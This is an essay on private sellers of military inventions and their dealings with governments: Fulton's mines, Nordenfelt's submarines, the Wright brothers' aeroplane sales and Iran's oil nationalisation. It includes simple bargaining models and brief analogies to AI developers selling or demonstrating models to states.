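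The reason is that the two weapons suited different navies. Fulton wrote that the submarine was meant to let weaker naval powers attack stronger ones. Someone had to bring drifting mines close to an enemy harbour, which the stronger navy could do more easily. Pitt made this point to Fulton over breakfast in July 1804, saying that the invention in its present state would benefit the powers that commanded the seas. Fulton agreed that this would hold as long as nobody introduced submarines, and he thought any other country would need years to perfect one.

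Some naval officers thought even the mines were a mistake. Fulton recalled one objection in *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions*, a pamphlet he addressed to the US Congress in 1810. Earl St Vincent, a former head of the Admiralty, had called Pitt "the greatest fool that ever existed" for encouraging a kind of warfare that those who commanded the seas did not want and that could end their command. Fulton estimated that 6,600 mines cost as much as one of the largest warships, so if every country had such weapons, the country with the most ships would have the most to lose.

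Using the mines also gave the secret away. After one attack, the French found a clockwork firing lock on the beach. Fulton was also not the only possible supplier. Another American inventor, David Bushnell, seems to have offered France a submarine in 1797. Paying Fulton to keep quiet would have delayed a rival's submarine only if others could not build one without him.

### What Fulton was paid

The attacks on Boulogne did little damage. Fulton blamed faults in the mines and corrected them. On 15 October 1805 he blew up an anchored brig, the *Dorothea*, in front of a crowd of naval officers, one of whom had said shortly before that he would eat dinner in its cabin with the mine underneath. Six days later Nelson defeated the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar, and the danger of invasion passed.

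With little demand left for the mines, Fulton tried to sell his silence. In December he asked for £60,000, less £10,000 he had already received, and £2,400 a year for life, which he would forfeit if he broke the agreement. In January 1806 he told Pitt that he had come to England less to help the country than to show how much harm he could do to it, and that ministers could prevent this harm by reaching an agreement with him.

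Fulton's threat was weak because he had few other customers. France had rejected him, and he said he did not want to arm any country but his own, where President Jefferson had not answered his letters. His outside option was therefore poor, and Britain had no need to match it.

Pitt died that month, and the new ministers sent the dispute to arbitration in August 1806. The four arbitrators, two from each side, agreed that a mine exploding under a ship would destroy it. But the government's arbitrators doubted that anyone would risk hanging to use such a weapon, or that the mines would stay in place in a storm. They also argued that Napoleon would not use mines that would destroy France's own trade. According to Fulton, the arbitrators signed their decision within an hour after he left the room.

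They refused Fulton the £40,000 but let him keep £10,000 the government had already given him, along with £5,000 in salary for 25 months. The government had spent another £11,353 on his equipment. The U.S. Naval Institute article treats the £10,000 as a payment for leaving France, but Fulton's accounts date it to late 1804, after the first attack on Boulogne. He described it as a reward for giving up other work, coming to Britain and explaining his weapons.

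Britain paid £15,000 to keep Fulton away from France for two years, then declined to pay for his permanent silence. Trafalgar made the mines less useful to Britain but gave it even more reason to suppress a weapon that favoured weaker navies, so the victory does not fully explain the refusal. The arbitrators' objections suggest that they did not believe the threat, and later events largely supported their view. Fulton blew up another brig at New York in 1807 and published an account of his mines, with engravings, in 1810, but practical submarines were still decades away.

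### Nordenfelt's four submarines

Unlike Fulton, who tried to keep his submarine secret, Nordenfelt advertised his. In September 1885 he demonstrated his first boat at Landskrona in Sweden to 39 representatives of several European navies, Japan and Mexico, according to a history blog, Greek War Equipment (2009). Greece bought it in 1886, and the Ottoman navy responded by ordering two.

| Boat | Buyer | Dates | Result |
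|---|---|---|---|
| Nordenfelt I | Greece | Bought 1886 | Greek navy discarded it in 1901 |
| Nordenfelt II (*Abdülhamid*) | Ottoman Empire | Launched September 1886 | Fired a torpedo while submerged |
| Nordenfelt III (*Abdülmecid*) | Ottoman Empire | In service 1887 | Apparently never had torpedo tubes |
| Nordenfelt IV | Russia | Built 1887 | Ran aground off Denmark on delivery |

The Greek boat displaced 60 tons, carried a crew of three and could make nine knots on the surface and four underwater, according to Navypedia's *Nordenfelt I submarine*. It could fire its torpedo only on the surface, because the crew shut down the steam engine to dive. 19th Century Torpedoes' *Nordenfelt Class Submarines* credits the *Abdülhamid* with firing the first torpedo from a submerged submarine. The naval history site RNSubs describes the boats as fast and manageable near the surface but unstable when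 fully submerged.

Sources disagree about some details. Aytan (2023), a Turkish naval officer and historian, dates the launch of the *Abdülhamid* to 6 September 1886, but Covert Shores' *Nordenfelt submarines* puts the launch of both Ottoman boats in 1887. The claim that the torpedo tubes were missing comes from a military history blog, Last Stand on Zombie Island. A chronology in 19th Century Torpedoes' *Nordenfelt, Thorsten* lists the Russian navy as the fourth boat's buyer, but the navy never received it. *The Engineer* reported in 1890 that a buyer had taken it as scrap iron and broken it up, according to 19th Century Torpedoes' *The Nordenfelt Submarine Torpedo Boat*.

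Aytan concedes that the Ottoman boats were too primitive to be effective in operations but argues that they deterred Greece and Russia. That is hard to test, since both countries' restraint at sea could have had other causes. But it would explain why customers kept coming. A submarine can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, and each navy that learned of a rival's submarine became a possible customer.

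### Zaharoff

Popular accounts credit all this to Basil Zaharoff, Nordenfelt's agent in the region and later one of the most famous arms dealers in Europe. In the usual story, he sold a boat to Greece, frightened the sultan into buying two, and then frightened the tsar with news of the Ottoman boats.

The order of the sales is right, and the Ottoman navy was responding to Greece. Zaharoff's warnings to the two rulers are much harder to document. Naval officers from several countries had seen the first boat at Landskrona, so the Ottomans had little need for Zaharoff to tell them it existed. In some versions, Russia also buys two submarines, but Nordenfelt built only one for Russia. Fiction has helped spread the legend. As Greek War Equipment notes, the *Tintin* comics parody Zaharoff as Basil Bazarov, who sells to both sides of a war he helps to provoke.

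The evidence for Zaharoff's later career is firmer. In 1934 the Electric Boat Company, an American submarine builder, told a Senate inquiry that it had paid him commissions on business in Spain.

### The exclusivity problem

Greece had the only submarine among the three rivals for a few months at most. A buyer that expects its rivals to catch up this soon will pay less. In an invented example, a weapon is worth 100 to state A if A alone has it and 40 if its rival B has it too. Once A has the weapon, B will pay 40 to catch up. For simplicity, each state pays the most it is willing to.

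| What A believes and what the seller does | A pays | B pays | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A believes the promise and the seller keeps it | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A does not believe the promise and the seller sells to both | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| A believes the promise and the seller breaks it | 100 | 40 | 140 |

A should be suspicious because, as the last row shows, the seller can earn another 40 by breaking its promise once A has paid. If A expects that, it pays only 40, and the seller's freedom to sell to B leaves it with 80 instead of 100. If B would pay more than 60, though, the seller would earn more by selling openly to both than by offering exclusivity.

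The economists Preston McAfee and Marius Schwartz analysed this problem in 1994 for a supplier that contracts with several competing firms. Once one firm has signed, the supplier and another firm can both gain from terms that hurt the first. Firms foresee this and offer the supplier less. A common remedy is a clause entitling each buyer to any better terms the supplier gives a competitor, but McAfee and Schwartz showed that such clauses often fail. Such a clause would have done little for Greece, because the Ottomans' submarines left it worse off whatever they paid for them.

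Fulton proposed a better remedy in September 1806, when he offered the new prime minister, Lord Grenville, his "neutrality" in exchange for an annuity that would stop if France or any other country used weapons like his against Britain. He would lose the annuity even if someone else had invented those weapons independently.

In the example, A could pay 40 at once and 3 a year for ever. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the yearly payments are worth 60 today, which brings the total value to 100. A seller that then sold to B would gain 40 but lose the yearly payments, so it would keep its promise not to sell. With a fixed number of instalments, the seller would be tempted to sell to B once the remaining ones were worth less than 40. A lifetime annuity has a similar weakness, because an inventor has less to lose as he ages.

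The arrangement also requires the buyer to detect a secret sale, and the seller to trust the buyer to keep paying. Fulton had dealt with three prime ministers in about two years, so he had reason to doubt that a government would keep paying. He also gave Britain reason to doubt him when he told the arbitrators that even £20,000 a year would not stop him from giving the weapons to the United States if it needed them. Britain and the United States went to war in 1812. In a March 1813 letter, quoted by the editor of a 1914 reprint of his pamphlet, Fulton reported that he had prepared at least nine mines in New York and was expecting the enemy.

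Nordenfelt would have found a secret sale difficult, because he had to build each submarine and ship it abroad, which took months. A secret sale would be much easier for an AI developer that only had to copy a file.

### How states took control of arms makers

A government can also deal with a private arms maker by limiting whom it may sell to. One of the oldest methods was to make weapons in state arsenals, such as Woolwich in Britain and Springfield in the United States. But arsenals could not prevent private inventors from designing better weapons. A British law of 1859 allowed an inventor who was willing to sell a military invention to assign it to the war minister, who could then keep the patent secret.

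Export licensing let the home state block an arms sale without getting the inventor's consent or paying the firm to hold back. Britain required licences for arms exports from 1931, and the US Neutrality Act of 1935 made arms makers register with the government and obtain a licence for each export.

France went further in August 1936, when Léon Blum's left-wing government passed a law that let it expropriate arms factories, with compensation. It took over selected plants and left much of the industry in private hands. The factories were in France and the state was already their main customer, so the owners could not easily take their business elsewhere. A British royal commission considered nationalisation the same year but recommended tighter government control instead.

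The US Senate's special committee on the munitions industry, chaired by Gerald Nye of North Dakota, heard about Zaharoff's commissions. Between 1934 and 1936 it held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses. It found that arms companies had bribed foreign officials and agreed to divide markets. Electric Boat, for example, had split the world's submarine business with the British firm Vickers. A bare majority of the committee wanted the government to own enough factories to make its warships and most of its other weapons, while the minority preferred strict regulation.

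The committee did not prove that arms makers and bankers had drawn the United States into the First World War, as many Americans believed. It reported that the evidence did not show that arms makers alone had started wars, but argued that letting them frighten governments into buying weapons endangered peace. The inquiry lost its funding in early 1936, after Nye accused the late President Wilson of misleading Congress about the Allies' secret treaties.

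Historians still disagree about what the committee achieved. Critics have blamed it for spreading a conspiracy theory and for encouraging the neutrality laws that later restricted American help to countries fighting Germany. The historian John Wiltz argued in the 1960s that its evidence weakened the case against the "merchants of death", and that the committee had less influence on the neutrality laws than critics supposed. The bribes and market-sharing agreements are less disputed, because the committee took much of its evidence from the companies' own files.

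## The Wright brothers' attempts to sell the aeroplane to governments, 1905–1909

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, had a practical aeroplane by October 1905, when it flew 24 miles without landing. Before they first sold one in February 1908, they negotiated with the American, British, French and German governments but would not let any of them see it fly, because a government that had seen it might no longer need its inventors. Fulton had withheld his drawings from a French committee for a similar reason.

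Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described the general problem, now called the disclosure problem. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and then they may not need to pay. The usual remedy is a patent, which lets an inventor show an invention and sue anyone who copies it. The Wrights received an American patent in May 1906, but they expected lawsuits to be slow and expensive, according to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Failed*. Patents would also have been much harder to enforce abroad.

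In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1905), a letter to an engineer who advised the brothers, Wilbur wrote that he thought agreeing on a price would be easier than "overcoming incredulity without showing so much of the machine" that buyers would think they could copy it.

### Washington and London, 1905

Dayton History Books' *The Wright Brothers* reproduces much of the correspondence from Fred Kelly's authorised biography of 1943. Orville read and corrected Kelly's manuscript, so the biography gives the Wrights' side.

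In January 1905 the brothers wrote to their congressman, Robert Nevin, about the 105 flights they had made the year before. They offered to sell the government either machines that met an agreed specification or everything they knew, with a licence to use their patents. Officials at the army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification took the letter for another crank letter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Airplane Offer* (2002). The board replied that it did not pay for experiments and that the machine would first have to reach "the stage of practical operation". The brothers had not asked for money to experiment, but the board had some reason for caution, since the War Department had spent $50,000 on the unsuccessful flying machines of Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution.

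The Wrights tried again in October. This time the board asked for drawings and descriptions detailed enough to show how to build the machine, which was the information the brothers were selling. They asked instead what the machine would have to do in a trial, and whether the government wanted a monopoly. The board answered that it would not set requirements until a machine had flown horizontally with an operator on board, although the Wrights' machine had been doing so for nearly two years.

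The British War Office was more interested. An officer had visited Dayton in 1904, and in February 1905 the War Office asked for terms. The brothers proposed charging £500, about $2,500, for each mile of the longest trial flight. Britain would pay only after the trials, and only if a flight reached ten miles. On these terms, the 24-mile flight that October would have cost Britain £12,000.

The War Office wanted its military attaché in Washington, Colonel Foster, to see a flight before it signed. By the time he asked for a date in November, the brothers had finished flying for the year and taken the machine apart. They offered to introduce him to witnesses. He replied that the War Office already had many descriptions from supposed witnesses and wanted him to see a flight himself. Wilbur told Chanute that he did not want to bargain "after the goods have been partly delivered".

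The brothers' solution was to have the buyer sign a contract before seeing the machine. The contract would fix the price and the required performance. The buyer would then watch a trial and pay only if the machine passed. This way, the brothers would not have to show anything until the buyer was committed to paying for a machine that worked. But the buyer still had to decide what a successful machine would be worth without having seen one.

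### The French option

Captain Ferdinand Ferber, a French army officer who built gliders, asked the Wrights for a price in 1905. In October he added that his own progress had made the French government less willing to pay a large sum. The brothers congratulated him and said they would reduce their price to one million francs, or $200,000, although they had never named a higher one. They also told him, as Wilbur Wright explained to Chanute, that his success would help them, because a practical French machine would force other European governments to come to the Wrights at once.

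In December Arnold Fordyce arrived in Dayton on behalf of a French syndicate that proposed to buy a machine and give it to the French government. Chanute and the brothers suspected that the War Ministry had secretly sent him, to avoid embarrassment if the Wrights turned out to be frauds. On 30 December the brothers gave him an option to buy one machine, with instruction, for a million francs. The buyer had to deposit 25,000 francs by 5 February 1906 and the rest by 5 April, or lose the first deposit.

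The brothers soon regretted giving the syndicate five weeks of exclusivity without payment. When it asked for a machine that could carry two men and climb to 300 metres, Orville replied in *Wright Brothers, by Orville Wright, to Arnold Fordyce* (1906) with two prices. The machine would cost 2,000,000 francs if the brothers could not supply other governments until three months after completing the contract, and 1,200,000 if they could sell their existing design elsewhere at once. So they wanted an extra 800,000 francs for a delay that could have lasted until the summer of 1907.

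The War Ministry paid the 25,000 francs itself, because tension with Germany over Morocco made an aeroplane for scouting attractive. In March it sent a commission to Dayton under Commandant Bonel, who had watched an earlier French machine fail and did not believe any heavier-than-air machine could fly. The commission saw no flight, but it met witnesses, looked at photographs and got to know the brothers. Bonel became its most enthusiastic member, and the commission urged Paris to buy.

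By then the Moroccan crisis was ending, and the ministry began to ask for more. According to Dayton History Books, it wanted the machine to reach 1,000 feet, though the brothers had never flown much above 100. The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* puts the figure at 600 feet and adds that France wanted another year of exclusivity. The option lapsed on 5 April, and France forfeited its deposit.

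A month later the brothers offered Britain a machine with instruction for $100,000, and the data needed to build more for a further $100,000. Count Gleichen, the new British attaché, visited Dayton in August and was impressed, but thought the price exorbitant. Britain put its money into its own research and turned the brothers down in December. By then the brothers suspected that Britain had only wanted to keep track of their progress, because aeroplanes would make an island easier to reach. That motive would match the naval objections to Fulton's mines, but the price and the British research programme are enough to explain the refusal.

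### Paris and Berlin, 1907

Wilbur went to Paris in 1907 and found an oil businessman, Henri Deutsch de la Meurthe, who was willing to form a company if the government would buy aeroplanes. The war minister was favourable, provided the machine could reach 300 metres. But the newspaper owner behind Fordyce's syndicate had a letter from the previous minister promising that any purchase would go through his paper. When the owner complained, the new minister asked Deutsch to withdraw.

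Fordyce then brought the brothers a proposal from a man whom Dayton History Books describes as "high in government circles". The brothers would raise the contract price from 1,000,000 to 1,250,000 francs, and the man would receive the extra 250,000. Wilbur said the contract could include the extra money only if it named the recipient. The talks continued for weeks and ended without an agreement.

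In Berlin the brothers offered to carry two men at forty miles an hour and to fly for an hour before Germany paid anything. The officials agreed that this was fair and could not see why anyone would offer it without a working machine. They still would not sign, because they feared becoming a laughing stock. To most people, such a contract would look as foolish as one for a perpetual motion machine. Instead the officials promised verbally to buy on those terms if they saw the flight. The brothers were willing to accept this, but contracts elsewhere kept them from returning to Germany in time.

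### The sale to the US Army

The American board wrote to the Wrights again in May 1907, after President Roosevelt's office sent it a magazine cutting about them. The brothers asked $100,000 for the first machine. The board could not spend that much without Congress's approval, and the talks stalled until autumn, when an army lieutenant who had met the Wrights in France urged his commander to act. That November or December, Wilbur told officials in Washington that the price would be $25,000.

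On 23 December the army invited bids for a machine that could carry two men at forty miles an hour, stay up for an hour and hold enough fuel for 125 miles. Forty-one people replied, but only three put down the required deposit of ten per cent. J. F. Scott asked for $1,000, Augustus Herring $20,000 and the Wrights $25,000. The rules did not let the board pass over a lower bid, so it accepted all three in order to take the Wrights'. Scott withdrew at once and Herring never produced a machine to test.

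Wilbur Wright (1908) told Chanute that the board had known the brothers' price beforehand and had called for bids to avoid criticism. The tender may also have solved the problem that had stopped the Germans, because officials who invited anyone to meet a published specification did not have to vouch for the Wrights.

| Date | Buyer | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1905 | Britain | £500 for each mile of the longest trial flight | Britain wanted to see a flight first |
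| December 1905 | French syndicate | 1,000,000 francs ($200,000) | Option lapsed in April 1906 |
| Mid-1906 | Britain | $100,000, or $200,000 with design data | Britain declined |
| May 1907 | US Army | $100,000 | Board lacked the money |
| February 1908 | US Army | $25,000 | Army accepted |
| March 1908 | French investors | 500,000 francs (about $100,000), plus shares | Both sides signed |

The fall in price from $200,000 to $25,000 overstates how much value the invention had lost. The French price included formulas for designing other machines and a period of exclusivity, while the army was buying a single machine. The French investors, led by Lazare Weiller, bought both government and commercial rights for France and its colonies. Wilbur Wright told Chanute that the brothers also got 20,000 francs for each of four further machines and half of the founders' shares, which carried half of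 the profits after interest.

Both buyers signed before seeing a flight and would pay only after successful trials, so the brothers' original method eventually worked. Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans on 8 August 1908 and silenced the French sceptics. Orville began trials for the army soon afterwards at Fort Myer, Virginia. On 17 September a propeller split and the machine crashed, injuring Orville and killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. Orville's earlier flights had convinced the army, which extended the deadline, and the brothers completed the trials in 1909, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Things Are Looking Up*.

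### Why a free trial did not persuade officials

A trial that costs the treasury nothing can still put an official's reputation at risk. The Wright brothers promised not to charge if their machine failed, but in that case the official would still have signed a contract with two bicycle makers for an impossible machine. The country would benefit if it flew, but the more an official doubted that it would, the worse the risk looked.

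Evidence from witnesses was also much less persuasive by the time it reached a ministry. Fordyce, Bonel and Gleichen all went to Dayton and came away impressed without seeing a flight, but their superiors had only their reports. Frank Lahm, an American member of the Aero Club of France and the father of the lieutenant, had his brother-in-law interview witnesses, including a farmer who had kept cutting corn while the machine circled overhead. When Lahm read the findings to the club's aviation committee, most of those present decided that someone had fooled his informant.

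Wilbur Wright (1908) believed that asking half or even a quarter as much would not have changed the result of any negotiation. That seems plausible for Germany, where the officials did not object to the price. It seems less plausible for Washington, where the board had said it could not afford $100,000 but agreed to buy within months of hearing that a machine would cost a quarter of that. The price clearly mattered there, though it may not have been decisive, because officials had also become readier to believe in flight.

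A successful trial would also have left buyers unsure how soon others could build a machine as good. Two weeks later Wilbur Wright called this one of the most serious obstacles and wrote that it rested on the principle that "what one can do, others can do". A state that expects to have its own aeroplane in a year will not pay much for someone else's.

### The value of a lead that may not last

A seller who turns down an offer today may get a better one later, or may find that rivals have caught up. In an invented example, a seller asks 200. Each year there is a 30 per cent chance of a sale at that price. If there is no sale, there is a 40 per cent chance that the seller loses the lead, and the price falls to 25. Otherwise the seller begins the next year in the same position. If W is the value of waiting, then:

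W = 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × (0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × W)

The last W appears because a seller who still has the lead faces the same prospects again. Solving the equation gives 67 ÷ 0.58, or about 116. If we ignore interest, the seller should take any certain offer above 116, even one far below the asking price. The seller has only about a 52 per cent chance of ever getting the 200.

The answer depends heavily on how long the seller expects to stay ahead.

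| Chance each year of losing the lead if there is no sale | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| 10% | 167 |
| 20% | 144 |
| 40% | 116 |
| 60% | 98 |

In late 1906 Wilbur wrote that nobody else would develop a practical aeroplane within five years. If rivals have a 20 per cent chance of catching up each year, the lead lasts five years on average. A seller who believed this would refuse an offer of 140, but that would be a mistake if the chance were actually 40 per cent.

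The same figures show when a demonstration is worth the risk. Suppose that flying in public would raise the chance of a sale this year to 60 per cent, but rivals would certainly catch up if nobody bought. The seller could then expect 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 25 = 130, which is better than waiting. This assumes that a buyer who has seen the machine will still pay 200. If seeing it lowers the price to 150, the seller can expect only 100 and should keep the machine hidden. So the Wrights' secrecy made sense only if buyers could learn a good deal by watching.

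Copying the machine seems to have been harder than the brothers feared. Chanute had published photographs, scale drawings and structural details of their 1902 glider, and by early 1904 Frenchmen were building at least six gliders based on it. Most performed so poorly that some of the builders suspected Chanute of misleading them. In 1907 the brothers had a Paris firm of precision engineers copy their engine. The firm expected its more careful work to produce more power, but the copies produced less than the original. If people with drawings or an engine to copy struggled, officials watching a flight would probably not have learned enough to build an aeroplane.

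Rivals were making progress anyway. Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, flew 60 metres in October 1906 and 220 metres in November, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Europe Spreads Its Wings*. Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circle in January 1908. These flights were far shorter than the Wrights' 24 miles, and Wilbur insisted they had hardly affected the negotiations. He thought the failures of French inventors did more harm, because they made officials doubt that any aeroplane could be practical.

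The Wrights lost their lead after they began flying in public. In July 1909 Louis Blériot, who had watched Wilbur fly at Le Mans, crossed the English Channel by air. The following month, 23 aeroplanes flew at a meeting in Rheims and between them broke all the Wrights' speed and altitude records. The American Glenn Curtiss was selling a machine for $5,000 while the brothers asked $25,000. They sued him for infringing their patent and won in 1914, but by then his company was the largest aircraft maker in the United States.

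Wilbur's forecast was therefore too optimistic as a guide to business, since the lead lasted less than four years. It is harder to say that he was wrong about the engineering, because he had predicted how long others would take to solve the problem independently, and by 1909 they had seen his solution.

### Keeping a place for the home government

The Wrights held back from selling abroad by choice, as no American law prevented it. According to Kelly, they at first wanted to offer their own government a worldwide monopoly on the invention, and they wrote to Nevin before agreeing on anything with Britain. In October 1905 Wilbur Wright told Chanute that they would give the American government another chance before accepting any foreign contract. The French option let them deal with Washington at any time.

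The day after France's option lapsed, the Wrights tried to revive it. In a letter listed by RR Auction as *Wilbur and Orville Wright Typed Letter Signed on Negotiations*, they offered France one year of exclusivity and the return of its deposit, provided that the United States was "excepted entirely". France did not accept. The American exception may have made the offer less attractive, but it probably did not end the deal, because France had accepted a similar exception in December, when it feared a war over Morocco.

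Going to Washington first also put the Wrights' foreign sales at risk. The American army turned them down, and a foreign official who already doubted the machine would wonder why. In December 1905 Wilbur Wright proposed "complete suppression" of the correspondence because the refusal would hinder sales elsewhere.

The Wrights' loyalty to the United States also weakened their position with the army. In the first section's example, the developer gets more from its home state because the state fears it will sell elsewhere. The Wrights had promised themselves never to exclude the United States, so the board could ignore them for more than two years and still buy. When it asked about exclusive use in June 1907, they replied that a recent contract prevented them from offering it. The army had lost the chance of a monopoly, but it still got its aeroplane for an eighth of the price they had asked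 France to pay.

The brothers also had moral doubts about exclusivity. Chanute argued that one government should keep the machine secret, which he thought would promote peace. Wilbur Wright replied that the brothers did not want the responsibility of choosing that government without knowing how it would use the invention. Chanute (1906) later conceded that such a government might use the machine to attack its neighbours.

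### Proving what an AI model can do

An AI developer can prove its claims more easily than the Wrights could. It can let a government test a model over a network without handing over the weights. The government can choose the questions, keep them secret until the test and check the answers itself. The two sides can also agree beforehand on a set of tasks, a pass mark and a price, as in the Wrights' contract.

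Such testing still gives a government part of what it would be buying before it pays. If it asks the model to find weaknesses in a rival's software, it can keep the answers whether or not it buys. With enough answers, it could also train its own model to imitate the developer's, a method called distillation. The developer can limit the number of questions, but then the test proves less. Even a few good answers show that the capability exists, which may persuade a government to pay for its own project instead.

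By asking questions, the government also shows the developer what it wants the model for. If the developer's home state can read those questions, a foreign government may leave out the military tasks it cares about most, and then it won't learn how well the model does them. A test also cannot guarantee that the developer will keep supplying the same model, or show the buyer how soon a competitor will offer one as good.

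## Oil in Iran, 1951–1954, and the evidence on when states seize

The Wright brothers could dismantle their airplane and hide it until a government signed a contract, but an oil company has to build its wells, pipelines and refineries where the oil is, and the government there can seize them. Iran seized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's facilities in 1951. The company, now BP, was Britain's largest single investment abroad, and the British government held most of its shares. Iran could still pump oil afterward but could hardly sell any. A coup removed Iran's government in 1953, and the company returned in 1954 as one member of a consortium.

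### The terms Iran wanted to change

In 1901 William Knox D'Arcy, a British investor, bought the right to look for oil in most of Iran for 60 years, in return for 16 per cent of the profits. His drillers found oil in 1908. When the Depression reduced Iran's income from the concession, the ruler, Reza Shah, cancelled it and negotiated another in 1933. The new concession gave Iran four shillings for each ton of oil, a fifth of the dividends above a fixed amount, and a guaranteed minimum. It ran until 1993, 32 years longer than the old one. The company relied on Iran's promise in the contract not to cancel it or change its terms by law, even though Iran had just cancelled the previous one.

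By the late 1940s the terms looked poor for Iran. After the war the British government limited the company's dividends, which also limited Iran's one-fifth share of them. Britain also collected more in tax from the company than Iran did in royalties. Between 1945 and 1950 the company made about £250 million in profit, while Iran received £90 million. In 1949 the company offered a royalty of six shillings a ton, but an Iranian parliamentary committee led by the nationalist politician Mohammad Mossadegh rejected the offer.

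On 30 December 1950, the American companies that produced Saudi Arabia's oil agreed to share their profits equally with the Saudi government. This cost them very little, because American law let them subtract the new Saudi tax from the tax they owed at home. Their payments to Saudi Arabia rose from $66 million in 1950 to about $110 million in 1951, and their American taxes fell from $50 million to $6 million. After that, few Iranian politicians could defend accepting less than half the profits from Iran's oil.

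### Nationalisation and the boycott

Iran's parliament voted to nationalise the oil industry on 15 March 1951, a week after an assassin killed the prime minister, Ali Razmara, who had opposed it. Mossadegh became prime minister at the end of April. The law allowed Iran to set aside up to a quarter of its net oil income for the company's claims. That summer a British minister offered an equal split of profits if a British organisation kept running the industry, but Mossadegh refused. Iran invited the company's British staff to work for the new National Iranian Oil Company, but they declined, and the last of them left the refinery at Abadan in October.

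Iranians could keep some of the wells and part of the refinery running. Selling the oil was harder, because a few large Western companies owned most of the tankers and controlled most of the markets. Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anyone who bought what it regarded as its own oil. In June 1952 the British brought the *Rose Mary*, a tanker carrying Iranian oil, into Aden, where a British colonial court awarded the oil to the company. Iran did better at the International Court of Justice, which ruled by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction over Britain's complaint. Japanese and Italian buyers also won cases in their own courts in 1953, but they took only a few cargoes, at large discounts.

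| Year | Iranian output, barrels a day | Iran's income from oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | About 660,000 | £16 million (about $45 million) |
| 1952 | Under 30,000 | Almost nothing |
| 1957 | About 720,000 | More than $200 million |

The boycott worked because other countries had oil to spare. Companies increased production in Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, and between 1950 and 1952 world output grew by more than three times what Iran had produced. Two decades later, Libya and the other members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, acted together and were much harder to replace.

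In August 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped organise a coup against Mossadegh, in which 200 to 300 people died. The new government signed an agreement with a consortium of oil companies in 1954. Anglo-Iranian held 40 per cent of the consortium, American companies another 40, Royal Dutch Shell 14 and a French company 6. Iran kept legal ownership of the oilfields and received half of the profits, while the consortium ran the industry and decided how much to produce.

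Anglo-Iranian lost its monopoly, but Iran paid it £25 million in compensation, and the other consortium members paid it about £32 million and then ten cents on each barrel until they had paid another $510 million. The American companies gained most for the least effort, since they had owned none of Iran's oil before. Iran ended up with the equal split of profits that Saudi Arabia had obtained without seizing anything and that Britain had offered in 1951. At the 1950 rate, three years without exports cost Iran about £50 million in royalties. The threat of seizure seems to have improved Iran's terms more than the seizure did, since the company had offered much less before Iran threatened to nationalise.

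### The obsolescing bargain

Iran's two attempts to rewrite its concession fit a pattern that the economist Raymond Vernon named the obsolescing bargain in 1971. Before a company invests, it can take its money elsewhere, and nobody knows whether the country has oil or copper worth extracting, so the government offers generous terms. If the project succeeds, the risk is over and the company can't take the mine or the wells away. The terms then look like a gift to foreigners, and the government asks for more. The country's own engineers and officials also learn the business over time, so the government depends less on the company.

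Theodore Moran described this process in a 1974 book on Chilean copper. Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, ran the largest mines. They paid little tax in the 1920s, but by the early 1950s Chile was taking more than half of their profits. In 1955 it cut taxes to encourage new investment and set up a copper department, whose staff learned how the industry worked. The state bought 51 per cent of Kennecott's main mine in 1967, and in 1971 Congress voted unanimously to nationalise all the large mines. President Salvador Allende deducted so much for past "excess profits" that the companies received no compensation for their main mines.

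Kennecott had expected this, so it financed its last expansion with loans instead of its own money and sold the future copper to customers in Europe and Asia under long-term contracts. A seizure would then also harm its lenders and customers. Chile took the mine anyway. Its copper output was slightly higher in 1972 than in 1970, partly because the companies had just enlarged the mines. The military government that overthrew Allende in 1973 paid compensation but kept the mines. Chile could produce and sell copper without the companies, whereas Iran had not been able to sell its oil.

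Rich countries also change the terms of finished investments. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45 per cent in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1982. The pattern is less clear in manufacturing. In Mexico's car industry, local businesses came to depend on the foreign firms and lobbied for them, which may have strengthened the firms' position over time.

### The share that keeps a state from seizing

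No court can hold a sovereign state to its contract with a firm, so the contract has to be self-enforcing. A simple calculation with invented numbers gives the share of income the state must receive for it to honor the contract.

Suppose an asset earns 1 each year and the state receives a share s. The state values income a year from now at d times the same income today, where d is its discount factor. If it keeps the contract for ever, its income is worth s ÷ (1 − d). If it seizes the asset, it gets the whole 1 in the first year, while everything still works, and a fraction k in every later year, because it runs the asset less well or has trouble selling the product. That is worth 1 + dk ÷ (1 − d). The state therefore keeps the contract if

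s ≥ (1 − d) + d × k

| Fraction the state can earn alone (k) | Share needed if d = 0.9 | Share needed if d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 86% |

A government that expects to lose power soon may care little about later years, as in the right-hand column, and so needs a larger share to leave the firm alone. The firm also has to recover its investment. If that takes a quarter of the income, the firm can invest safely where d is 0.9 and k is 0.3, but not where d is 0.9 and k is 0.8, because the state would need 82 per cent. Both sides then lose a project they could have shared. A state may therefore be better off if it can't run the asset alone, because firms will be willing to invest there.

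Seizure is more tempting in a good year that the state expects not to last. If this year's income is 3 and income then returns to 1, the state compares s × (3 + 9) with 3 + 9k. When k is 0.3, the share it needs rises from 37 to 47.5 per cent. When k is 0.8, it rises only from 82 to 85 per cent. A permanent tripling of income would leave the shares at 37 and 82 per cent, because it would triple the value of the contract as well as the value of seizure. The firm could also offer a bigger share for the good year only. With k at 0.3, 79 per cent of this year's income and 37 per cent afterwards would be just enough to prevent seizure.

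The formula implies that, on income alone, Iran would have done better to keep even the old terms than to seize. If we count only the company's £250 million and Iran's £90 million, Iran was getting about 26 per cent. At a discount factor of 0.9, that share would have been enough to deter seizure only if Iran had expected k to be below about 0.18, while an equal split would have been enough up to 0.44. Iran's output in 1952 was about 4 per cent of its 1950 level, and Iran never had the first year of full income that the formula assumes.

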